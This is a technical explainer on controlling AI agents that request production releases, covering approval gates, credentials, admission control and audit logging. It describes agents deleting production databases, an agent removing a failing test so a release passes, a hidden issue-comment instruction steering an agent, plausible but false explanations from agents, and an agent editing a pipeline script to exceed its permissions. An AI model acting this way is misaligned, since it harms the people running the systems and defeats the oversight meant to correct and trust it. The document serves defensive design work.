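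Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Interruption works for a long coding task that is going wrong, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent deleted it within seconds.

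None of these studies measured approvals of production releases. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of command prompts in a day, while Nadia might review two releases a week, so the 5% figure should not be applied to her. The results still suggest that a team should ask for her approval rarely to preserve her attention. GitLab lets administrators set each agent tool to always allow, always ask or always deny. For the payments service, the team could allow reads and staging releases without a prompt and require one approval for each production release. The approval request should show the digest, the test results and the differences from the running version, so that Nadia can judge the whole release at once.

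Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and does not offer auto mode as a replacement for this kind of approval. To test its own gate, a team could copy the study's design and occasionally submit a harmless request that looks dangerous, to see whether the approver rejects it.

### Emergency access

Suppose version 2.4.1 starts double-charging customers at 3 am, while Nadia is asleep. A gate that waits up to seven days for her answer would let the double charges continue. The team therefore needs emergency access, an exception agreed in advance that lets someone act without the usual approval.

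The simplest solution is to approve the rollback in advance, so that the most common emergency needs no exception. When Nadia approves 2.4.1, she could also approve a return to 2.4.0, identified by its digest, for the next 24 hours. Maya's agent could then roll back immediately but could not release anything else. Bazar's server is stricter, since every rollback needs a newly signed token, and the project describes no emergency bypass. Somebody with the signing key has to be available to sign the token, or an engineer with direct access to the cluster has to repair it by hand.

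For other emergencies, the team has to decide who can skip the gate. The natural choice is the engineer on call, who should sign in again with a personal account. An agent may prepare the change but should not be able to declare the emergency, because it could then treat an ordinary refusal as an emergency. The exception should remove only the wait for a second person. The control plane should still check the engineer's identity and the digest, and still block actions that a rollback never needs, such as deleting a database.

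The access should also end automatically, perhaps after an hour, and the engineer can request another hour if the incident continues. If a team instead sets Harness's threshold to `all` during an incident, that setting stays in force until someone changes it back.

A second person should review the emergency change on the next working day, comparing what the engineer did with the reason given and checking that the emergency access has ended. GitLab recommends keeping a structured record of each exception, including the approver and the policy version in force. If the records include emergency access for routine releases, the normal approval process is probably too slow, and the team should add approvers or require approval for fewer changes.

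## How is a permitted request carried out?

Nadia has approved version 2.4.1, so the delivery control plane can start the release. The typed request names the payments service, the digest `8f3a` and production. The control plane can turn this request into a pipeline run, in which a runner (a machine or process) executes the pipeline's steps. It can also turn the request into a promotion, which changes the desired state in Git for a GitOps controller to apply. In both cases, Maya's agent receives an identifier for the release and uses it to read the status.

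### The pipeline form

Harness' *Tools reference* shows how an agent starts a pipeline. The agent first fetches a template of the values the pipeline needs, then calls the `harness_execute` tool. For Maya's release the arguments might be:

```json
{
  "resource_type": "pipeline",
  "action": "run",
  "resource_id": "deploy-payments",
  "inputs": { "tag": "2.4.1" }
}
```

If a required value is missing, the server returns an error that lists the expected values, and no run starts. Otherwise a runner works through the steps, which might fetch the package, update the cluster and test the new version. The agent can look up the run by its execution ID. Harness also adds links to its web interface, so Maya can check the run herself.

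Red Hat's *Deploy Ansible MCP server on Ansible Automation Platform* describes a route in which an MCP server validates the agent's call and an automation controller runs the job. It warns that the chat may show different results from the platform's own interface, because the AI tool processes the output before displaying it. A model may also summarise a result wrongly. The server is a preview that Red Hat does not recommend for production.

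### The GitOps form

Kargo groups artefact versions into a fixed set called Freight. It promotes Freight by committing the new version to Git, and starts a promotion to production only if no other is in progress. According to Akuity, Kargo updates the promotion's record at each step, so a failed push appears there as well as in a build log.

Once the commit is pushed, Git lists version 2.4.1, but the cluster may still be running 2.4.0. The agent should wait to report success until Kargo marks 2.4.1 as verified in production.

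The control plane also has to name the exact Freight. Kargo's *Working with Stages* describes a shortcut that promotes the current candidate from a given source, but Kargo chooses that candidate when the command runs. If version 2.4.2 arrived after Nadia's approval, the shortcut could release it instead of the version she approved.

| | Pipeline run | GitOps promotion |
|---|---|---|
| What the control plane starts | A series of steps with the request's inputs | A change to the desired state in Git |
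| What changes the cluster | A runner that receives credentials for the job | A controller that already has access |
| When the release is finished | When the last step succeeds, if the steps include a health check | Some time after the commit, when the cluster matches Git and is healthy |
| A later manual change to the cluster | Stays until the next run | The controller can reverse it |
| The same request again | Repeats every step | Changes nothing if Git already lists that version |

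Pipelines suit work that consists of actions, such as moving data between databases, while GitOps suits services whose whole configuration fits in files. Many teams combine them. Eid's *What Is a Promotion Control Plane?*, a post on Akuity's site, cites a survey of Argo CD users in which the share using Kargo for promotions rose from 2% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. The survey does not separate promotions that agents requested from those that people requested.

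### Credentials for the runner

The runner needs access to production, but a stored password or key would recreate the problem in the PocketOS case, where the agent found a token in a file. Workload identity avoids this by letting a running job prove what it is and receive temporary credentials. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange for GitHub Actions, which for Maya's release would go like this:

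1. In advance, the platform team tells the cloud provider which workflows may use the production role.
2. When the release job starts, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the job's repository, branch, environment and workflow.
3. The job presents the token to the cloud provider, which verifies the signature and compares the token's contents with the team's conditions.
4. If they match, the provider returns credentials that work only for the duration of the job.

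The identity token in GitHub's example expires after five minutes. Maya's agent asked for the release, but neither the token nor the cloud credentials pass through the agent's conversation or machine.

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, has an equivalent. Its hosted service obtains new credentials for every plan and every apply, and discards them when it removes the run's temporary environment (HashiCorp, *Dynamic provider credentials*). The token described in HashiCorp's *Workload identity tokens* identifies the phase of the run. AWS documents separate settings for a planning role and an applying role, so a team can give the planning phase read-only access to the infrastructure.

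GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* requires at least one condition in the first step, because otherwise untrusted repositories could request credentials for the same role. Conditions based on names need care, because someone else can take over an abandoned name. Before July 2026, GitHub's default identifier for a job used only the names of the organisation and repository, so the new owner could produce the same identifier as the old one. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent ID numbers in the identifier. Older repositories keep the previous format until their owners opt in to the new one or someone renames or transfers the repository.

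### Holding the release to what Nadia approved

The Harness example above passes only a movable tag, so the runner could fetch a package that Nadia did not approve. If the pipeline builds from source, `tag` selects a Git tag, which someone can also move, while the alternative input `commit_sha` selects one exact commit. For a finished package, the control plane should pass the digest and the cluster's configuration should contain it:

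```
registry.example.com/payments@sha256:8f3a...
```

Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* states that Kubernetes accepts a digest wherever its configuration names a container image, the packaged program that Kubernetes runs. Digests also keep a release consistent across machines. The documentation for Prowler, a security scanning tool, warns that if someone pushes a new image under the same tag during a deployment, some machines may fetch the old image and others the new one.

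A saved plan serves the same purpose for infrastructure. In HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, `terraform plan -out=tfplan` writes the proposed changes to a file, a person reviews them, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries out the operations in that file. If the pipeline runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, Terraform makes a new plan and applies it immediately, so an earlier approval does not cover the new plan. HashiCorp advises using automatic approval only for non-critical infrastructure.

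A saved plan can become outdated while it waits for Nadia to review it. Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the infrastructure it manages. A reply on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that each version of the state has a serial number and that the plan file stores the number it started from. If Nadia reviews a plan based on state 41 and another run has since produced state 42, Terraform will not apply her plan. A change that someone makes by hand in the cloud provider's console does not alter the serial number, so this check would not detect it.

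Plan files also contain a full copy of the configuration, the state and any variables, which may include passwords. The control plane should therefore keep the file and give the agent only a summary with the secrets removed.

A digest establishes that the package is the one Nadia approved, but not where it came from. Build provenance supplies this. It is a signed statement of which source and which build process produced an artefact, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework that defines a format for it. For example, the container image of *ocm-mcp-server* comes with SLSA provenance and a signature made with a tool called Cosign. Before releasing 2.4.1, the control plane could check four things:

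- The signature on the provenance is valid.
- The digest in the statement is `8f3a`.
- The source is the payments repository.
- The builder is the organisation's own build service.

A package that an agent built on Maya's laptop would fail the last check. A package built from a harmful commit would pass all four if it went through the normal build, because provenance describes only a package's origin.

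### Admission control at the cluster

None of these checks apply to the kubectl command on Maya's laptop, which goes straight to the cluster's API server, but admission control can still stop the command. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission control runs inside the API server, after the server checks the sender's permissions and before it saves the change. Mutating controllers run first and may alter the request, such as by filling in a default. Validating controllers then accept or reject the result, and if any of them rejects it, the server refuses the whole request.

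A pipeline's runner, Argo CD and an engineer with kubectl all change the cluster through the API server, so one rule can cover all of them. Suppose the payments cluster accepts only images with a digest and a signature from the build service. The kubectl command from the second section named the tag 2.4.1 instead of a digest, so the cluster would reject it even though Maya's role allows the edit. *Admission Controllers 101*, from the Kubernetes policy engine project Kyverno, notes that signature checks need a dynamic controller, which calls a separate service, because the check has to fetch more information about the image.

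In the GitOps form, the cluster can reject a commit when Argo CD tries to apply it, so Git lists 2.4.1 while production keeps running 2.4.0. The policy check that *ocm-mcp-server* makes on each proposal avoids this late rejection because it is a dry run against the hub's own admission rules. *ocm-mcp-server* describes this as the same control that governs a person's `kubectl apply`, but the nine policies it supplies apply only to changes labelled as coming from its own server. A team would have to widen those policies to cover changes made by people.

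Admission control has several gaps:

- It does not cover requests that only read data, so it cannot stop an agent from reading a password that its role permits it to see.
- The separate service may be unreachable. According to groundcover's *Kubernetes admission controllers*, the setting `failurePolicy: Fail` then rejects the request, while `Ignore` lets it through.
- A privileged user can delete the rules. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that ordinary admission webhooks do not check changes to their own configuration, because this would create a circular dependency.
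- It covers only the cluster. A Terraform change to a cloud database or a command sent to the database itself never reaches it.

To prevent admission rules from being deleted through the API, Kubernetes (2026) introduced an early test feature in version 1.36 that loads them from files on disk before the API server accepts any requests. An agent with administrator rights in the cluster but no access to those files could not then remove these rules that way.

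An optional Kubernetes controller forwards certain labels from a request to an outside service that decides which images to allow. The documentation suggests using such a label to request an emergency, or "break-glass", override. Kubernetes does not validate the label, so an agent that writes the configuration could add it. The outside service should honour the label only after finding a matching emergency record.

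### Repeated, competing and cancelled requests

Suppose the control plane starts Maya's release, but the connection drops before her agent receives the run identifier. The agent cannot tell whether the release started and may send the request again. With a pipeline, the second request could start another run that repeats every step, including a change to the database.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client sends with a request and with any retry of it. If the control plane has already received the key, it returns the identifier of the first run instead of starting another. The program around the model should create the key, because the model might generate a different one for each attempt. Terraform's saved plans give some protection without a key. Once the first apply has changed the state, the state's serial number no longer matches the one in the plan,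 so Terraform rejects a second apply.

When different requests arrive together, such as a promotion to 2.4.2 and a rollback to 2.4.0, a lock lets only one run at a time. Kargo's check for a promotion in progress works as a lock on one environment. Terraform can lock its state if the team stores it in a system that supports locking, and HashiCorp also recommends letting only one plan await approval at a time. A rollback should not have to wait for the release that caused the problem to finish, so the control plane needs a way to stop that release first.

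A faulty agent may also send many slightly different requests. Keys and locks won't stop these, but a rate limit can, for example by allowing three production releases of the payments service an hour and exempting rollbacks. Size limits also help. By default, *ocm-mcp-server* rejects any proposal larger than 256 KiB and any automatic scaling rule that could start more than 100 copies of a program.

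Harness gives agents instructions for aborting a run as well as retrying one. Aborting stops the remaining steps from running but does not undo the finished ones. If the pipeline has changed the database but not yet installed 2.4.1, an abort leaves version 2.4.0 running against a database it was not written for. In the GitOps form, cancelling after the push leaves the commit in Git, and Argo CD will still roll it out. The control plane should therefore report which steps have finished. It should also require a separate permission for aborting, since an agent that can abort any run could interrupt somebody else's rollback.

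### Staged release

A staged release, also called a canary release, sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases the share if the measurements stay healthy. Argo Rollouts, a companion to Argo CD, does this within one environment. The number of requests that a faulty version receives is:

**exposed requests = requests per minute × minutes × share of traffic**

Suppose the payments service handles 1,000 requests a minute and the team needs ten minutes to notice a fault in version 2.4.1. At 5% of traffic, the faulty version receives 1,000 × 10 × 0.05 = 500 requests in that time, compared with 10,000 at full traffic.

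The smaller share also provides less evidence. If a fault affects a proportion f of requests at random, the probability that at least one of n requests triggers it is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of appearing in the 500 requests, so the stage would probably end without a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 requests, or an hour at 5% of traffic. Ten minutes is enough to catch a version that fails constantly but not a rare error, and a service with little traffic may need days.

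The number of requests exposed to a release does not measure the damage, because one request could corrupt data that every customer uses. Before a release starts, someone should set the conditions for stopping it, so that the agent that requested it does not also judge its success. Akuity says the paid edition of Kargo can automatically return an environment to its last stable version when verification fails.

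### What rollback cannot undo

Kargo's rollback restores the earlier package and configuration exactly. It does not reverse what 2.4.1 did while it was running.

| What happened during the release | What remains after the return to 2.4.0 | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.1 deleted customer records | The records are still missing | Restore a backup, which may lack recent changes |
| The release removed a database column | 2.4.0 may fail because it needs the column | Recreate the column and recover its contents |
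| 2.4.1 charged customers twice | The charges stand | Refund them |
| 2.4.1 wrote a password to a shared log | Other people may have copied it | Replace the password |
| Terraform replaced a database | Restoring the old configuration does not bring back the data | Restore a backup |

Teams can keep a release reversible by making destructive changes separately. To remove a database column, for example, they first release a version that no longer uses it. Once they are sure they will not need the old version, they delete the column in a separate request with its own approval.

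"Rollback" can also mean different operations. In *ocm-mcp-server*, it deletes the object through which the hub delivered the change rather than installing an earlier version. An approver should check which operation the platform will perform.

### The pipeline definition problem

Suppose Maya's agent is allowed to start the `deploy-payments` pipeline but not to delete the production database. The pipeline runs the script `release.sh` from the payments repository, where the agent can push code. The agent could add a database deletion command to the script and then request an ordinary release. The control plane would allow the request because the agent is allowed to start that pipeline, and the runner would execute the deletion with valid credentials.

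An agent permitted to start a pipeline can run whatever the pipeline's definition and repository contain. If it can edit either one, it can do anything the pipeline's credentials allow, even if its own role permits less. Short-lived credentials do not prevent this, because the harmful command runs while they are valid. Nor do the digest and provenance of 2.4.1, because they describe the package and not the script that installs it.

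Harness's MCP server can both start a pipeline and create or update its definition, including one stored in Git. Harness checks the user's permissions on these calls, so a team can deliberately grant one power without the other. Even planning a change can expose credentials. HashiCorp warns that if a pipeline passes secrets to Terraform when it tests proposed changes, anyone who can propose a change can discover those secrets.

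GitOps only partly solves this problem. Kargo's built-in steps perform fixed operations and do not depend on a deployment script in the payments repository. But anyone who can write to the production directory can still make Argo CD install any program the cluster accepts, which is another reason to have admission rules.

The usual remedies are:

- Let the agent start production pipelines but not edit them.
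- Require a person to review changes to pipeline definitions, the scripts they call and the production directory, and run production pipelines only from the reviewed branch.
- Run builds and tests in jobs that have no production credentials.
- Include the exact commit of the pipeline definition in the approval, so that a later edit requires a new one.
- Put the production steps in a shared workflow that the agent cannot edit, and give production credentials only to that workflow.

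GitHub includes the shared workflow's repository, file and branch in a field of the job's identity token, `job_workflow_ref`. The cloud provider can require a particular value, so a job that uses an altered copy from another repository receives no credentials. If that value names a branch, anyone who can change the branch can still change what runs with the credentials. A team can also require an exact commit through a related field, `job_workflow_sha`, but it then has to update the condition whenever it changes the workflow. The shared workflow must also contain its own deployment commands, because if it calls `release.sh` from the payments repository, the agent's edited script will run with the approved workflow's credentials.

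## What is recorded about each request, and for how long?

Suppose a customer discovers in November that version 2.4.1 charged her twice in October. An investigator needs to know who asked for the release, exactly what the agent requested, why the control plane allowed it and which package ran. The investigator can find all this out only if each system recorded its part at the time.

### A complete record for Maya's release

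The record below covers the promotion that Nadia approved, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | `req-7f21` | The control plane creates it when the call arrives |
| Person and agent | Maya, through `release-agent` | The verified token |
| Client and session | Client name and version, session `s-118` | The agent's client |
| Reason for the change | Maya's instruction and a link to the ticket | Maya |
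| Request as received | `promote_release`: payments, 2.4.1, staging to production | The tool call |
| Resolved target and digest | The production cluster, `8f3a` | The control plane's own lookup |
| Facts used | Tests passed on `8f3a`; change window open | The test system and the calendar |
| Policy version | Commit `b90e` of the policy repository | The policy engine |
| Decision and its reason | Approval required, because the target is production | The policy engine |
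| Approver | Nadia, for digest `8f3a` | The approval gate |
| Run identifier | Run 5120 | The deployment tooling |
| Result | Version running and healthy | The health check |
| Times (UTC) | Received 13:02:11, decided 13:02:12, approved 13:40:05, started 13:40:06, verified 13:52:30 | The control plane's clock |

The record needs to include both the request as received and the resolved digest. Only the digest reliably identifies the package that ran, but the original request shows that the agent asked for a movable tag, which could explain a later mistake.

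The decision depended on both the policy version and the facts at 13:02, including the calendar, which someone might edit the next day. With a record of both, an auditor can repeat the evaluation and check that it gives the same answer.

The separate times show that the request waited about 38 minutes for Nadia and the rollout took about 12 minutes. The control plane should also write an entry at each stage instead of only at the end. If the control plane crashes at 13:45, the team will find entries for the request, approval and start but none for the result, and will know to check production.

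Generic logging rules require less than this. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) lists six details for an audit log entry: the user, the type of event, the time, success or failure, the origin, and the affected data or system. An entry with only these details would show that Maya's agent changed the payments service but might not show which digest the agent installed or who approved it.

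### One identifier across several logs

The control plane's record covers only part of the release. Suppose a pipeline commits the new version to Git and Argo CD applies it. The pipeline, Git, the cluster and the cloud provider each keep their own history, with their own numbering. To join them, the control plane can pass `req-7f21` along with the work:

1. The control plane gives the identifier to the pipeline as an input and stores the run number that the pipeline returns.
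2. The pipeline writes the identifier in the commit message and in the payments configuration file, as an annotation (a free-form label).
3. Argo CD applies the file, which puts the annotation on the payments deployment in the cluster.
4. If the pipeline needs cloud access, it includes the identifier in the name of its temporary cloud session.

A search for `req-7f21` could then return entries like these:

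```
control plane  req-7f21: promote payments 8f3a, Maya via release-agent
pipeline       run 5120: request_id=req-7f21
Git            commit 3be7: "Promote payments", Request-ID: req-7f21
cluster        argocd updated payments, annotation req-7f21
cloud          session deploy-req-7f21: read registry
```

Without the annotation, the cluster's log entry would name only Argo CD. The annotation appears in the Kubernetes log only if the team has chosen to log the content of requests as well as their metadata. AWS includes the session name in its log, but the job has to set that name when it requests credentials.

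Some products join their logs by user instead. Workato's *MCP Control Plane* describes a gateway log of every tool call and a separate history of the jobs those calls start. To connect the two, Workato, which sells automation software, copies the caller's name, email address and groups into each job. An investigator can then see who started a job but may not be able to tell which call started it. In Cloudflare's example, Joe's details would match the sessions of all three of his agents.

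A search by name can also miss entries. When an agent made by Datadog, a monitoring company, acts for a user, Datadog's log records the agent in the ordinary user fields and the person in separate `delegator` fields. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* therefore tells investigators to search both. It also warns that the log does not distinguish agents built by customers or other companies from ordinary use of an API key, although the log does mark actions that come through Datadog's MCP server.

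As a last resort, investigators can match entries by time if the clocks agree. In the record above, the release started one second after Nadia's approval, so a cluster clock running two seconds slow could make the change appear to come before the approval. PCI DSS requires synchronised clocks for this reason.

An investigator can also start with a change in the cluster's log and use the identifier to look for the request behind it. A change with no identifier may have come from the kubectl command on Maya's laptop. PCI DSS assessors work in this direction too, choosing recent changes and tracing them back to the change documents. Anyone who can edit the configuration file could copy an old identifier, so the digest and the time should match as well.

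### Refused requests

Suppose the control plane refuses a request to release 2.4.1, and the agent then removes the failing test, as in the earlier example, and its second request succeeds. A log of only successful requests would contain one valid release. If the log also included the refusal, an investigator would know to check what changed between the two requests.

A team can also use refusals to judge its rules. In its July guide to governing agents, GitLab recommends tracking how often an approval rule pauses an action and how often someone then blocks or modifies that action. If nobody ever does, the rule may be interrupting people for no benefit. A rule that often blocks legitimate releases may be too strict.

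The record should distinguish a blocked request from a failed one. Cloudflare's WriteGuard classifies each call as successful, failed or blocked. A blocked promotion leaves production unchanged because it never started, but after a failed one somebody has to check whether it altered the database before stopping.

Logging settings can determine which access decisions are kept. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes an agent platform that logs a refused tool call as a warning, with the permissions it would have needed, but logs the decision to permit a call only at the debug level. Many teams discard debug messages in production because there are so many. They would keep the refusals but lose the decisions to permit calls, though the platform logs the tool's execution separately at a higher level.

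Some requests fail before the control plane has verified who sent them. If the token is invalid, the record should mark any name taken from it as unverified and leave out the token itself, because another service might still accept it. An agent stuck in a loop can repeat a request thousands of times and get the same refusal each time. The control plane can store the first refusal in full and count the rest.

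### What three products document

Akuity, CloudBees and Cloudflare each describe what they record about an agent's actions. The table compares those descriptions with the complete record.

| Product | What the description mentions | What it does not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Akuity's Agentic Control Plane | The user, and a tag that marks the action as an MCP action | Session, request as received, digest, policy version, reason for the decision, approver, run identifier, result, times |
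| CloudBees Unify | The user, organisation, tool and parameters | Client and session, digest, policy version, decision and reason, approver, run identifier, result, times |
| Cloudflare's WriteGuard | The server, tool, risk tier, outcome, user, client, session and duration | Digest, policy version, reason for the decision, approver, run identifier, start and end times |

The Akuity row comes from Xu's comparison of the company's two products. The CloudBees row combines the company's overview of its MCP server with *Understanding MCP privacy and data handling*, which lists what CloudBees can see. For WriteGuard, Roe-Meschke and Johnson mention the session when they explain how the product identifies an agent, and give the other fields when they describe the audit event.

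The products may record fields that their descriptions omit. None of these descriptions lists a timestamp, but all three products almost certainly record one, since an audit log is of little use without it. Other parts of a platform may also hold the missing details. Kargo, for example, keeps its own record of each promotion. WriteGuard checks tool calls of every kind, so there is no particular reason for it to store a package's digest.

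A buyer can use the last column as a list of questions for the vendor. The policy version and the approver matter most for releases, because an investigator cannot reliably reconstruct either later. A sample record of a refused production release is also worth requesting, because it would show whether the product has these fields and fills them in.

Other vendors publish more detail on particular fields. Workato lists the authentication method, the network address, and the inputs and outputs of each call. Redpanda records the time of each decision in UTC and shows both the agent and the identity accountable for it. According to its documentation, older events may show the type of actor as "Unknown", so an investigation covering the period before an upgrade may lack that detail.

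### Prompts, model versions and stated reasons

The complete record shows what the agent requested but only part of what led it to make the request. To find out the rest, an investigator needs the session: Maya's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the files and web pages the agent read, the model's replies and the results of earlier calls. The investigator also needs the exact model version, because a provider can update the model behind a general name and the new version may behave differently.

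A delivery control plane normally doesn't receive the agent's session. CloudBees, for instance, receives the contents of a tool call but not the conversation around it. The program that runs the agent therefore has to keep the session, and the control plane's record includes a session identifier that links it to that session.

GitLab runs both the agents and the platform, so it can record more. Its *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types of event, including the input sent to the model, the model's response, each tool call and each failure. But an organisation could wrongly assume it has these records. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, storage is off by default, although GitLab can still stream events to another system. A customer that runs its own gateway for AI requests must also configure it to forward events, or the dashboard stays empty. For some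 workflows, GitLab keeps the status, timing, model and tool names but no prompts or responses.

Many agents also explain their actions. Maya's agent might attach the sentence "Promoting 2.4.1 because Maya asked for the payments fix and all tests passed." The explanation is worth keeping because an investigator can check it against the facts. If the tests had failed, it would show that the agent gave a false account before the release.

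The sentence does not prove why the agent acted. A model generates its explanation as more text, and nothing checks that text against the computation that selected the tool call. If the agent followed a hidden instruction in an issue comment, such as "release the latest version immediately", it might still give Maya's request as the reason because that reason is plausible. An explanation written after an incident is even weaker evidence, since the investigator's question and the known damage can influence it. The agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases wrote their accounts under those conditions.

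A better test is to replay the saved session in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspicious comment. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator needs to run each version of the session several times. If the agent requested the release in 15 of 20 runs with the comment and in 1 of 20 without it, that would be good evidence that the comment influenced the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. The test requires the full text the agent read and access to the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

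PCI DSS requires a documented reason for changes to production. That reason should come from Maya or the ticket, because one written by the agent would describe the change but give no evidence that anyone wanted it.

### Secrets and personal data

A more detailed record can also do more harm if someone steals it. If the agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, a log of its inputs and outputs will contain the password too. Even a log limited to tool calls can have this problem. CloudBees warns that parameters may include text from the conversation if the agent puts it there.

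WriteGuard removes values stored under keys that it classifies as secret or sensitive, such as `password`. A filter that checks only key names would miss a password in a field named `notes`, so a team should also search the text for strings that look like access keys, tokens and card numbers. Pattern searches also miss some secrets, particularly ordinary words used as passwords.

A payments company can violate PCI DSS by what it logs. The standard generally forbids organisations other than card issuers from storing a card's verification code after the payment has been authorised, even in encrypted form. If Maya's agent outputs that code while investigating a failed payment, the code must not reach the audit log. Full card numbers may be stored, but only in unreadable form.

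A reasonable compromise is to keep two records. The main one contains the fields in the first table, which many engineers and auditors may need to read. The full session goes into a separate store that few people can open and that deletes its contents sooner. The main record can include a digest of the session text so an investigator can later confirm the text is the original. But a plain digest of a short secret is unsafe, because an attacker can compute digests of millions of guesses and look for a match. A digest that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the attacker does not have the key.

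### Card payments and SOC 2

PCI DSS applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect its security. The card brands and the banks that handle merchants' payments decide who must comply. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, version 4.0.1 has been the only active version since the end of 2024.

If the payments service is within the scope of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, Maya's company must keep its audit logs for at least 12 months. The latest three months must be immediately available for analysis, and the rest can be archived. The PCI Security Standards Council requires this because intrusions often go unnoticed for a long time. These periods apply to audit logs in general, whether a person or an agent caused the event.

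Under Requirement 6.5.1, the company's procedures for changes to production must include the reason for the change, its security impact, approval by authorised people, tests, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. The requirement sets no retention period for these documents, but the company should keep the approvals for at least as long as the logs, because an assessor who picks a change from the log will ask to see its approval.

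A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Customers often ask for one before they buy. The change-management criterion, CC8.1, calls for the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its systems, but it does not prescribe log fields or a retention period. When the report covers a period such as a year, the auditor tests a sample of changes from that period, so the company has to keep the records until the audit ends.

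A vendor's SOC 2 report covers the vendor's own controls. CloudBees mentions its SOC 2 status in its MCP server documentation, but a customer could not use that status as evidence that Nadia approved version 2.4.1.

### The EU AI Act

The logging articles of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system operates. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text of Article 19 on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can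 change the period. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For high-risk systems within products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision as reasons for the change.

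Maya's agent is probably not a high-risk system, since releasing payments software is not in itself one of the listed uses. An agent that manages critical infrastructure could be high-risk under the Act if it serves as a safety component there. The amendment's explanatory text narrows "safety component" to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or service efficiency.

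The software an agent releases can be high-risk even if the agent is not. If Maya's company used an AI system to assess people's credit, from December 2027 that system would need its own logs. The deployment record would show when each version went into service, which could help the company identify a substantial modification, but it would not replace those logs.

### Choosing a retention period

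If PCI DSS applies, Maya's company could keep the main record for at least 12 months and the full session for perhaps three months, unless an incident or a legal duty requires longer. Deleting sessions sooner limits how much conversation text a thief could obtain, but nobody could then replay a session from six months ago.

Retention periods also have to match across systems. If the pipeline service deletes its logs after 90 days, a search for `req-7f21` the following spring will find the approval and the Git commit but not the steps that ran. The company can copy the logs to its own storage before they are deleted. It should also check each vendor's retention period before relying on its copy. CloudBees, for example, refers questions about retention to its support team.

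## How far can the audit trail be trusted?

When an investigator searches for `req-7f21`, the entries may be incomplete, someone may have changed them after the control plane wrote them, or they may name the wrong actor. Completeness, integrity and attribution need separate tests, because a log can pass every cryptographic check and still omit a release, or include every release but name the wrong person for Maya's.

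### Missing actions

WriteGuard sends its audit events asynchronously, so the agent gets its response without waiting for the log. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that Cloudflare chose this to avoid adding delay. If a delivery control plane did the same, Maya's promotion could go like this:

1. The control plane promotes version 2.4.1, and production changes.
2. It returns the result to the agent.
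3. It places the audit event in a queue in memory.
4. The process crashes before it sends the event.

Production is now running a version that is not in the log. Cloudflare has not settled this for customers, and plans to use WriteGuard's private beta to learn what delivery guarantees they need.

Writing an entry at each stage closes this gap only if the control plane stores the first entry safely before it acts. In this two-record method, the control plane records that it is about to promote `8f3a` and waits for the storage system to confirm the record. Without that confirmation, it refuses the request. After the promotion ends, it records the outcome under the same request identifier.

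| Intent | Outcome | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The control plane attempted the action and recorded a result |
| Present | Missing | The action may have finished, stopped partway or never started, so somebody must check production |
| Missing | Present | A fault or a person has removed a record |
| Missing | Missing | The control plane did not start the action, unless both records are lost |

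When the control plane restarts, it should look for intents without outcomes, check which digest is running and add an outcome marked as recovered. This method delays each action until one write is confirmed. The delay hardly matters for a 12-minute rollout, but a team could reasonably keep asynchronous logging for calls that only read data.

The same ambiguity affects approvals and retries. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that a missing approval entry may mean that nobody approved the action or that the approval wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell these cases apart, but treat the problem as open.

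### Actions outside the control plane

Two records cover only the actions that the control plane starts. If an agent runs kubectl on someone's laptop, the change appears only in the cluster's own log. A team can find such changes by regularly comparing that log with the two records.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a strict version of this comparison. One list contains every change that actually occurred during an agent's run, and the other contains every action that the audit log marks as approved and successfully executed. The log passes only if the operations and targets on both lists match. For the payments service, a comparison might produce these results:

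| Control plane's log | Cluster's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted `8f3a` in production | Installed `8f3a` in production | The records agree |
| No entry | Changed the memory limit in production | Somebody bypassed the control plane, or its record is missing |
| Restarted the service in production | No entry | The control plane recorded an action that did not happen, or the cluster's log is incomplete |
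| Rolled back staging | Rolled back production | The action reached the wrong target |

Kubernetes makes some routine changes itself, such as replacing a failed copy of a program, so the team has to exclude those without also excluding other changes. For changes to a cloud database, the team has to compare the audit trail with the cloud provider's log.

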